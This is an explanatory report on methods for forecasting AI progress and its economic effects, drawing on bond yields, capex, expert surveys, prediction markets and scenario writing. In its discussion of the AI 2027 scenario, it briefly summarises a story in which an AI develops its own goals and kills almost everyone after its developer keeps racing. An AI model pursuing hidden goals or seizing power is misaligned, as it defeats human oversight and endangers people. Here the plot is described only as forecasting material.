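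In the simplest model, lower yields mean that investors expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. With γ = 2, the average release would have lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by γ.

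A change in the fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally worthless, so fear of it shouldn't change their relative price. Around the releases, ordinary long-term bonds became more expensive relative to protected ones, which suggests that investors also expected lower inflation.

Andrews and Farboodi find the implied changes in beliefs surprisingly large and consider other explanations, including Maresca's and Caballero's. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer another in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI raises growth, the government can repay its debt more easily, so its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower yield. Wachter and Wachter calculate that after 30 years, two extra percentage points of annual growth would leave US debt at about 65% of GDP instead of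 120%. They think this could offset 0.2–0.4 percentage points of any rise in yields. However, the price of insurance against a US default hardly changed around the time of most of the releases, which counts against this explanation.

The market's reaction may also depend on the kind of model released. Andrews and Farboodi report that Daniel Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

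If the event studies are right, investors take large economic effects from AI seriously. But expected growth is then harder to infer from the level of yields, because good news about AI may push yields down.

### What planned capex implies about productivity

Wachter and Wachter use investment instead of bond yields. In their June 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), they assume that companies don't knowingly waste money. They infer from how much Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are building that these companies must believe AI equipment has become far more productive.

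The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Occasionally the AI sector has a *boom*, a sudden jump in productivity, and its companies then want more equipment in the same proportion. The size of the jump therefore follows from how much they buy:

- In 2022, before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that this just replaced the quarter of their equipment that wore out or became obsolete each year, so they owned $620 billion worth.
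- From 2024 to 2027, the companies spend $2,452 billion. This includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate.
- Replacing old equipment takes about $1,405 billion of that. The other $1,047 billion raises the stock to $1,667 billion, or 2.7 times its old value.

The factor of 2.7 is inferred from spending and depends on an assumed replacement rate. If equipment lasts longer and companies replace 15% of it a year, the factor falls to 2.2. Newer spending forecasts change the factor less. Goldman's September forecast for the same five companies would raise it to about 2.8.

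Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They choose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, and they don't derive it from spending or prices. This produces three scenarios:

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
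| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average is 26% of extra GDP. If the yearly chance of a boom were 10% instead of 50%, the same scenarios would average 8.5%. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* advises treating the upper two scenarios as tail risks, but gives them a combined probability of 75%. Only the moderate scenario follows from the capex figures without the assumed 50% yearly chance.

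Even that scenario depends on the companies being right. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be too optimistic, as managers were in the late 1990s when their companies laid too much fibre-optic cable. The companies may also be competing for the same customers and planning for market shares that add up to more than the whole market. When Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company, the factor ranges from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

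The interest rate results fall between Chow and colleagues' prediction and Maresca's. Expected long-run growth reaches about 7% a year, but with a risk aversion of 3, the risk-free rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because future booms are uncertain and people keep saving in case they don't come. The equity premium rises by about three percentage points.

### Why a price-implied probability differs from a forecast

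Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance of an AI boom by 2035. A contract that pays one dollar if it happens should sell for less than 20 cents, before interest, because people will be richer then and need the dollar less. If a dollar is worth half as much to them after a boom, the implied probability is:

(0.20 × 0.5) ÷ (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 1) = 11%

If the contract instead pays out when AI causes mass unemployment, and a dollar would then be worth twice as much, the same 20% belief gives an implied probability of 33%. For extinction, the implied probability is zero whatever investors believe, since nobody would pay for money they can't spend. The difference between the price and the belief is a risk premium, which also affects prediction market contracts.

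Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer a 4% yearly chance of a boom after 2030, but this estimate depends heavily on the equity premium they assume. Adding a 5% premium to the 2.7% bond yield gives a required return of about 8%. Subtracting the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1% leaves expected dividend growth of about 7% a year, which they treat as the AI sector's growth. A boom adds 169% to productivity, so they divide 7 by 169 to get a yearly chance of about 4%. Share prices alone can't show which premium is right. With the same prices, a 3% premium would imply a yearly chance of 2.7%, and an 8% premium would imply 5.7%.

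Share prices are also hard to interpret because they depend on which companies earn the profits. A chipmaker would earn the same $200 billion a year from 20% of $1 trillion in industry profits as from 10% of $2 trillion. The 2023 paper on AGI lists other reasons a company's value might not track AI progress, such as competitors overtaking it or governments nationalising its profits. In Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around model releases.

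Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's argument that AI progress could raise share prices for this reason. Someone who fears losing their job to AI might pay extra for shares that would rise if that happened, even if they thought it unlikely.

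## What do expert panels and prediction platforms add?

Bond and share prices show what investors will pay for future money, so economists have to infer from them when investors expect AI to transform the economy. Surveys, panels and forecasting platforms ask people directly for a date or a probability. This avoids the risk premium, except where people trade for money, but the answer depends on who replies, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the replies.

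### A survey of published researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth round, in December 2024, it emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that about 10% replied and that 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

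The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI). In the AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire, HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording has hardly changed since. Respondents judge whether HLMI is feasible, not whether companies will adopt it. They also assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific work, so their forecasts are conditional.

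AI Impacts asked for forecasts in two ways in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Some respondents named the years by which they thought an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, while others gave probabilities for years that AI Impacts had chosen. AI Impacts then fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. It did not reward respondents for accurate forecasts.

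The latest round of AI Impacts' survey put the year when machines could do every task at 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 round and 2059 in the 2022 round. When the survey asked about every *occupation* instead, the answer was 2098. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first, but it is 56 years later. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends publishing two points on the probability curve instead of a single median year. Its example combines both questions and gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

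The result also depends on which average is reported. When asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the researchers gave answers with a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists. It also includes 60 *superforecasters*, people who predicted geopolitical events unusually well in earlier tournaments, as the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes. The institute usually reports each group's median answer.

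Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations. It attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. A median can hide wide disagreement. On a 2025 question about whether AI would help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, the median expert gave a 60% chance, but a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

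Asking the same people a question again shows whether they have changed their minds, which a survey of new respondents can't do. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

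The latest LEAP forecast of AGI comes from the same spring survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, "more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree" that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expected this, if it happened. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

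- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability and a year of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. A footnote in the same article defines the milestone differently, as the first year in which a commercial system beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and the two definitions could be met years apart.

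### The condition behind 2050

It is easy to misread the LEAP result as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The year applies only if a majority of panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert sees a 20% chance that they won't. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.80 roughly removes the condition:

| Year | Chance by then, if recognised before 2100 | Chance by then, without the condition |
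|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5%. If the conditional chance rises in a straight line between the last two rows, it reaches that level in about 2057.

This is approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and the chance that it comes by 2050, given that it comes before 2100, at 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers puts the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 at 10%, 40% and 18%, with a median of 18%. The institute could avoid the problem by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

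The date also depends on when most panelists accept that a system meets the definition. If a system met it in 2045 but they accepted this only in 2048, the date would be 2048.

An earlier LEAP question about the panel's future votes caused more serious confusion. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the institute for reporting expected vote shares as if they were probabilities. If every panelist expects 30% of the panel to say in 2030 that progress was rapid, that doesn't mean any of them thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance. The AGI question avoids this error by asking for the probability of a majority.

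### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Anyone can register and forecast on Metaculus. Each forecaster enters a full probability distribution and can change it at any time. Metaculus combines the distributions into a community forecast that gives recent entries more weight, and it awards points for accuracy. These points are a weak incentive on long-range questions, since forecasters may wait decades for them.

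Metaculus' harder question is "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" A single system has to pass a two-hour *Turing test* with text, images and audio, in which judges try to tell it from a human. It also has to assemble a complicated model car and do well on tests of general knowledge and programming. The easier question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, is about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass a less demanding conversation test and a test of ambiguous sentences, score well in school mathematics and succeed at the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge.

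On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for general AI and 23 August 2028 for weakly general AI. Both dates had moved later since 2025:

| When Metaculus showed the forecast | General AI | Weakly general AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | April 2030 | |
| July–August 2025 | July 2032 | May 2027 |
| Spring 2026 | September 2032 | April 2028 |
| July 2026 | October 2032 | August 2028 |

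The 2025 figures for general AI come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and the figure for weakly general AI comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). The Longterm Wiki preserved the spring figures.

In July 2025, forecasters expected to wait about 22 months for a weakly general system, and a year later they expected to wait about 25. The increase doesn't necessarily mean they thought AI was progressing more slowly, because the date also depends on when someone puts one system through all the tests. The tests include playing a 1984 video game, and AI companies have little commercial reason to have their best model do that.

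Metaculus's median can't be compared directly with LEAP's 2050 figure, because only the LEAP figure is conditional on the event happening this century. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1.4% chance that general AI would arrive after 2199. LEAP's rough estimate of 2057 is the better comparison, and it makes the gap about 25 years instead of 18.

### Traded contracts

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that usually pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. People conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance (HR NEWS, *Betting on the Ballot*, 2026). Traders who spot a wrong price can profit by correcting it, but the price may stay wrong for a long time if few people trade the contract.

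Much of the recent AI-related trading has been about Anthropic's planned initial public offering (IPO). By 28 October, traders had put $6 million into a contract on its timing, according to The Korea Times' *Prediction market bets set the tone for Anthropic's much-awaited IPO* (2026). A smaller market, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, had attracted $319,365 by 4 November. It showed a 65.5% chance that the company would be worth $1.50–1.75 trillion.

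That 65.5% is the midpoint between the prices for buying and selling a "yes" contract. Buying "yes" cost 68.3 cents. Buying "no" cost 37.3 cents, which is equivalent to selling "yes" at 62.7 cents. Anyone who thought the chance was between 62.7% and 68.3% therefore had nothing to gain by trading. Political markets have attracted far more money, with more than $1.48 billion on the American midterms. But the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, found that relatively small bets could move them, according to The Straits Times' *Prediction markets face US midterms test as election bets soar* (2026). Thinly traded AI contracts are probably easier to move.

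These contracts also provide little information about capability. Anthropic's valuation affects how much it can raise for chips, but it also depends on profits, competition and investor sentiment. According to *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026*, from the gambling site OnlineCasinoReports, Polymarket traders in July overwhelmingly backed Anthropic to be the leading AI company in 2026. Such a contract pays the same whether every company's models improve a lot or hardly at all.

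Manifold, where people trade with play money, has contracts closer to the subject. Its *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Metaculus's criteria, but only about 23 people had traded it when it showed an expected date of 2036. That date is a mean, which a small chance of a very late date can pull later than the median, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Metaculus's median of 2032. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* uses a LEAP question and had about five traders, so one person could have moved its price a lot.

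### An AI forecaster's 13%

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, had its forecaster estimate whether there would be "a significant pullback" in AI capex by 31 December 2026. In mid-August the system gave a 13% chance. FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) lists several ways in which the answer could turn out to be yes:

- **Total spending falls for two quarters in a row.** This could no longer happen in time, because companies will report their fourth-quarter spending only in early 2027.
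- **At least two companies cut their guidance by 15% or more.** The forecaster thought this very unlikely, since only the October results remained.
- **Companies cancel or delay several large projects.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google had already abandoned data centres because of local opposition. But they were mostly moving the money to other sites, and one forecast of the capacity that American cloud companies would build for themselves had changed by only about 1%.

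The 13% therefore covers two different outcomes. Companies might cut their spending plans, or a judge might count the cancelled projects as a pullback while total spending kept rising. FutureSearch doesn't split the figure between them, so a forecaster can't use 13% as the probability of a low-spending path. The October results made a real cut by the deadline less likely, although Microsoft did lower its guidance by only about 3%.

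In the November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a capex cut within six months. This doesn't contradict the 13%, because a cut by one company is a much easier condition to meet than a broad pullback, and six months from November runs well past the end of the year. The 52% is also the share of managers who expected a cut, not how likely they thought it was.

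The system can also forecast a full range of values. FutureSearch (2026) gave a median forecast of 0.12 GW for the computing capacity of Reflection AI, a newer laboratory. It estimated a roughly 25% chance that a larger company would hire away Reflection's staff, which pulled the low end of the range close to zero. It then slightly lowered the top of the range after considering factors such as the billions of dollars a laboratory would have to raise to reach a gigawatt.

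An AI forecaster can update its answer in minutes, but its answers may not be independent of human forecasts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question about human extinction or permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8% for the models, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers in the 2023 survey. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers probably echo the models' training data, including published polls. If so, agreement between a language model and a survey adds little evidence.

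### Why the dates are so far apart

An online survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, from 1 to 9 October 2026, gave much earlier dates than LEAP. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of respondents thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years, so the median answer was three to five years.

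| Source | When people answered | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | up to July 2026 | one system passes the harder set of tests | 2032 |
| Cybernews | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050 if before 2100, or roughly 2057 |
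| AI Impacts | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Differing definitions explain part of the spread in forecast dates. A system that matched a well-trained person on many tasks but fell short of the top 10% of professionals in some occupations would meet Cybernews's definition but not LEAP's. Yet Metaculus's definition of general AI includes a physical task that LEAP's leaves out, and its forecast date is 25 years earlier. Metaculus forecasters may think a fixed list of tests is much easier for an AI to meet than a standard that covers every occupation.

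Results also depend on who takes part. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. AI Impacts' survey probably includes too few company staff, because it recruits from conferences and journals where these companies now publish less. Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so people who already take AGI seriously may be more likely to forecast it.

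Judging whether a milestone has arrived can be difficult too. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, about seven traders gave a 76% chance that the system that meets Metaculus's criteria won't deserve to be called AGI. The question's creator will resolve it based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system AGI, so traders have to predict the creator's opinion as well as the technology.

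Some of the answers are also old. AI Impacts' data were more than 18 months old when it published them, and LEAP's AGI forecast came half a year before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

### Do panels know more than the models, or do they lag behind?

The LEAP survey offers a good test of how quickly its members take in new evidence. When it opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The rise in those 18 days was more than four-fifths of what the median expert had expected over eight months.

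An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December implies a doubling time of about seven months, which is the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025. Naam's rule of thumb gives a four-month doubling time for recent progress, and at that rate the horizon would have reached 6.4 hours. The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend.

The experts' longer forecast, a median 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, is harder to explain. If the horizon is 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027 even if it doubled only every seven months. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they didn't check one answer against the other. Superforecasters said 2028, which fits better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that benchmark results had outpaced the median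 forecast after an earlier wave too.

A panel that underestimates how fast benchmark scores will rise could still be right about AGI, if the main obstacles lie outside the benchmarks. Panelists can consider regulation, lost funding or work that no test measures, while most models have no term for these. They can also forecast effects that no compute model covers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, most groups expected average life satisfaction worldwide to rise only from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5–5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. In 2025, METR and the institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up if future systems achieved certain test results. People can answer such a question before there is data to fit a curve to.

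The most important omission is deliberate delay. Lifland and colleagues' November forecast assumes that nobody slows development on purpose, while a panelist has to allow for a slowdown. Suppose a model gives a milestone a 50% chance by some date without a slowdown. A panelist accepts that estimate, but thinks a slowdown is 40% likely and would reduce the chance to 10%. Their forecast is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 34%, although they agree with the model about the technology. Someone who expects no slowdown but thinks the model is too optimistic could also forecast 34%. LEAP's written explanations can distinguish these two people, but the number can't. If governments then ruled out a slowdown, the first person should move to 50% and the second should stay at 34%.

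## How are scenarios chosen and their assumptions reported?

A single probability can't show whether a forecaster expects a deliberate slowdown or doubts the technology. Scenarios separate these assumptions because the writer fixes some of them and works out what follows. The writer has to decide what to vary, how many scenarios to write, how to check that each is consistent, whether the set should cover everything that could happen, and whether to attach probabilities. These choices depend on what the scenarios are for.

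### What a scenario is for

A *most-likely story* follows one course of events that its writers find about as probable as any other told in the same detail. A *range of plausible paths* shows how different the future could be, often with no indication of which paths are more likely. A *stress case* describes a damaging course of events, used to test whether a policy or budget would survive it, and can be worth writing even if its probability is 2%. A *plan* describes a course of action its writers want people to follow.

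Stress cases, plans and forecasts should be judged by different standards. A stress case in which somebody attacks Taiwan's chip factories is not a mistake just because no attack happens. A plan should be judged by whether its steps would have produced the promised result, even if governments ignored it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) describes roughly what the group expected to happen, while its *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) sets out a course that the group recommends. The 13-year gap between the titles therefore does not reflect a change in the group's forecast. A plan still needs conditional projections of what would happen if governments followed it. In August 2026 the group began explicitly simulating the leading developer's training runs in its model, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

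### How the authors of *AI 2027* chose their year

When Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues began drafting *AI 2027* in early 2024, his median forecast for AI that can do all human cognitive work was 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

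The other authors had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s. Alexander therefore suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was only about a one-in-five chance that events would move faster. This fits the authors' own forecasts, since each gave at least a 20% chance that AI would outperform the best human programmers by the end of 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%.

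Some dates in the story did not come from a model. Eli Lifland, another main author, described the process in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team finished most of the compute forecast early and used it in the story largely unchanged. The forecasts of when milestones would arrive came later, when moving the plot by a year would have taken a lot of work. They influenced the spacing between milestones but otherwise served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

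The story splits into two endings when a committee of company and government officials, seeing signs that the AI has developed its own goals, votes on whether to slow down. In the ending the writers thought more likely, the company keeps racing and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and keeps control. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident.

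The two endings show the consequences of one decision, but they don't test the forecast of how fast AI improves, because both follow the same rapid progress up to the vote. Neither shows what would happen if investment fell in 2026.

### Why detail makes a story less probable

Take an invented story that starts with a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all coding by the end of 2027. The writer adds events one at a time, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened:

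| Event added | Chance, given the earlier events | Chance of the whole story |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do all coding by the end of 2027 | 30% | 30% |
| An American company gets there first | 90% | 27% |
| A foreign government steals the model | 40% | 10.8% |
| Washington takes partial control of the company | 50% | 5.4% |

The full story is less than a fifth as probable as its first line, but it may seem more convincing because the theft gives the US government a reason to intervene. Lifland thinks scenarios feel more real to readers than abstract arguments do, which is one reason the team wrote one.

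*AI 2027* includes some details that its authors themselves considered unlikely. They wanted to state exactly what goals the AI would develop, and co-author Lifland recalls giving the version they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If that detail turns out to be wrong, it will be only weak evidence against their forecast of when such AI will arrive. A critic has to separate the few claims the argument depends on from those that only add detail to the story.

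A writer who chooses the most probable event at every step will leave out surprises, even when at least one is likely over the whole scenario. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. The chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few such surprises, although each one would have given critics something improbable to point to.

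### How to build a set of several futures

*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that policymakers can use to stress-test their policies. The think tank built them between August 2024 and April 2025. It started with 25 things that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as independent of one another as possible. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, such as AI becoming able to make AI research at least three times as fast, or at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, signing a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

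Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The Centre looked at pairs and triplets of answers and removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it assumed that the US and China wouldn't enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up its own development. Strictly applying the four exclusions it describes would leave 210 combinations. Most of the remaining reduction came from grouping similar futures into about ten stories. Twenty experts with no direct affiliation to the AI industry then commented on the drafts. In response, the Centre added a second ending to its arms-race scenario, in which the rivalry lasts without open war.

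Some of the exclusions are debatable. The Centre ruled out a future with no treaty in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while America leads China by less than a year. By its own definitions, both could be true if the leading developer were Chinese. It also left out a scenario in which powerful open-weight models exist but nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy than misuse. Because the scenarios don't cover every outcome, it would be wrong to give them probabilities that add up to 100%. The Centre didn't assign any probabilities, because it wanted readers to take each scenario seriously.

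Investment is not among the nine questions. The Centre did not ask separate questions about a global recession or the easing of chip shortages because it treated them as causes of the factors it did vary. Its Plateau scenario assumes that spending slows, but other factors also differ in that scenario, so a reader can't tell how much difference the spending makes.

The Centre projected growth in the largest training run for each of its five scenarios. The starting rate ranges from 2.5-fold a year in Plateau to 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth later slows in every scenario. All five start below the four- to fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured, so none shows what would follow if that trend continued. The Centre used AI 2027's 3.4-fold growth rate for the leading company as a reference point.

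Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In their four scenarios, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because only the pace varies, the scenarios cover nearly every possible outcome. To keep each scenario consistent, the team scored its AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, including language, problem solving and physical manipulation. They also wrote two variants of each scenario. In one variant of the scenario where progress continues, for example, AI still can't work outside computers.

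Hobbs and colleagues gave no probabilities because they thought the future too uncertain, and the experts they consulted agreed that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the four scenarios. A reader learns that both a plateau and AI that broadly surpasses humans are plausible by 2030, but not whether "plausible" means 2% or 40%. A government deciding how much to spend preparing for each scenario has to estimate the probabilities itself. The analysis of capabilities stops at October 2025. AI has improved since then, so a plateau that began now would leave AI more capable than it is in the first scenario.

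*AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office (GO-Science), groups five scenarios under three rates of capability progress. It also varies security, adoption, effects on jobs and international cooperation, so scenarios with the same rate of progress can differ in how widely people use AI.

### Scenarios with probabilities

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave respondents three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030 and asked how likely each was. They also asked for economic forecasts, both under each scenario and overall. This Forecasting Research Institute survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

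In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents must judge how quickly anyone would use it.

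Progress could be fast in some areas and slow in others, which would match none of the scenario descriptions exactly. Karger and colleagues told respondents to choose the best match overall. This rule makes the three scenarios cover every outcome, so their probabilities can add up to 100%, but it also means one scenario can cover quite different worlds. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly imagined faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

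The table shows the economists' answers. The slow and moderate figures in its last row come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, an account of the study.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | |
| Median US growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Median US growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

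Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% probability, and the public gave it 18.1%. AI professionals expected economic growth of 5.3% a year by 2050 if progress is rapid, which is higher than economists expected. No group's median forecast came near the 30% growth that some writers on transformative AI discuss.

Readers can use the scenario probabilities to check whether the conditional forecasts fit the overall one. For 2025–2029, the weighted average of the conditional forecasts is 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47%, which matches the overall forecast of 2.5%. For 2045–2049, it is 2.59%, also close to the overall forecast for that period. Small differences are expected because these growth figures are medians, and an exact match is guaranteed only for means.

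Individual answers were less consistent. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to reconsider forecasts that contradicted each other, but when they fitted probability curves to the economists' answers, 11% to 21% of the sets of answers were still incoherent, depending on the question. In those sets, the economist's range for the overall forecast was too narrow given the probability they had assigned to the rapid scenario.

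Karger and colleagues divided the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and found that 95% of it lay within scenarios, so knowing how capable AI will be would leave most of the uncertainty about growth in place. Most of that 95% came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about how AI would affect growth in a given scenario accounted for 16% of the total variance, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.3%.

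A set of economic scenarios that varies only the pace of AI progress misses much of what these economists disagreed about, such as how quickly companies adopt AI and whether new jobs replace old ones. The 0.3% may be somewhat too low, because two people who chose "rapid" could have had different capabilities in mind, though Karger and colleagues think this effect was small.

The differences between scenarios also reflect more than the effects of AI. Economists expected 55.0% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. Karger and colleagues equate this gap to roughly 10 million lost jobs, but they acknowledge that a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ from one with slow progress in other ways too. If rapid progress is more likely under weaker regulation, for example, the weaker regulation could cause part of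 the gap.

### When forecasters assume different things

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project found that its authors had been forecasting under different assumptions. Its supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government intervention, but the authors hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed no slowdown. They agreed that all their future forecasts would assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible".

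The earlier forecasts are therefore hard to compare. In the previous section's example, a panelist allowed for a slowdown and lowered a model's 50% to 34%. Before August, two authors' dates could have differed for the same reason. If one author's date changed after August, the change could also have come from the new condition instead of new evidence.

The forecast excludes slowdowns because its authors thought this would be more informative than including their guesses about policy. Readers who want to know when a milestone will actually arrive have to add their own estimate of how likely a slowdown is and how long it would last.

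### How a most-likely year became a delay

In January 2026, newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction of superhuman AI. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several errors in this coverage. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared 2027, the year the authors had considered most likely back in 2025, with a later date from the group's new model. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new median.

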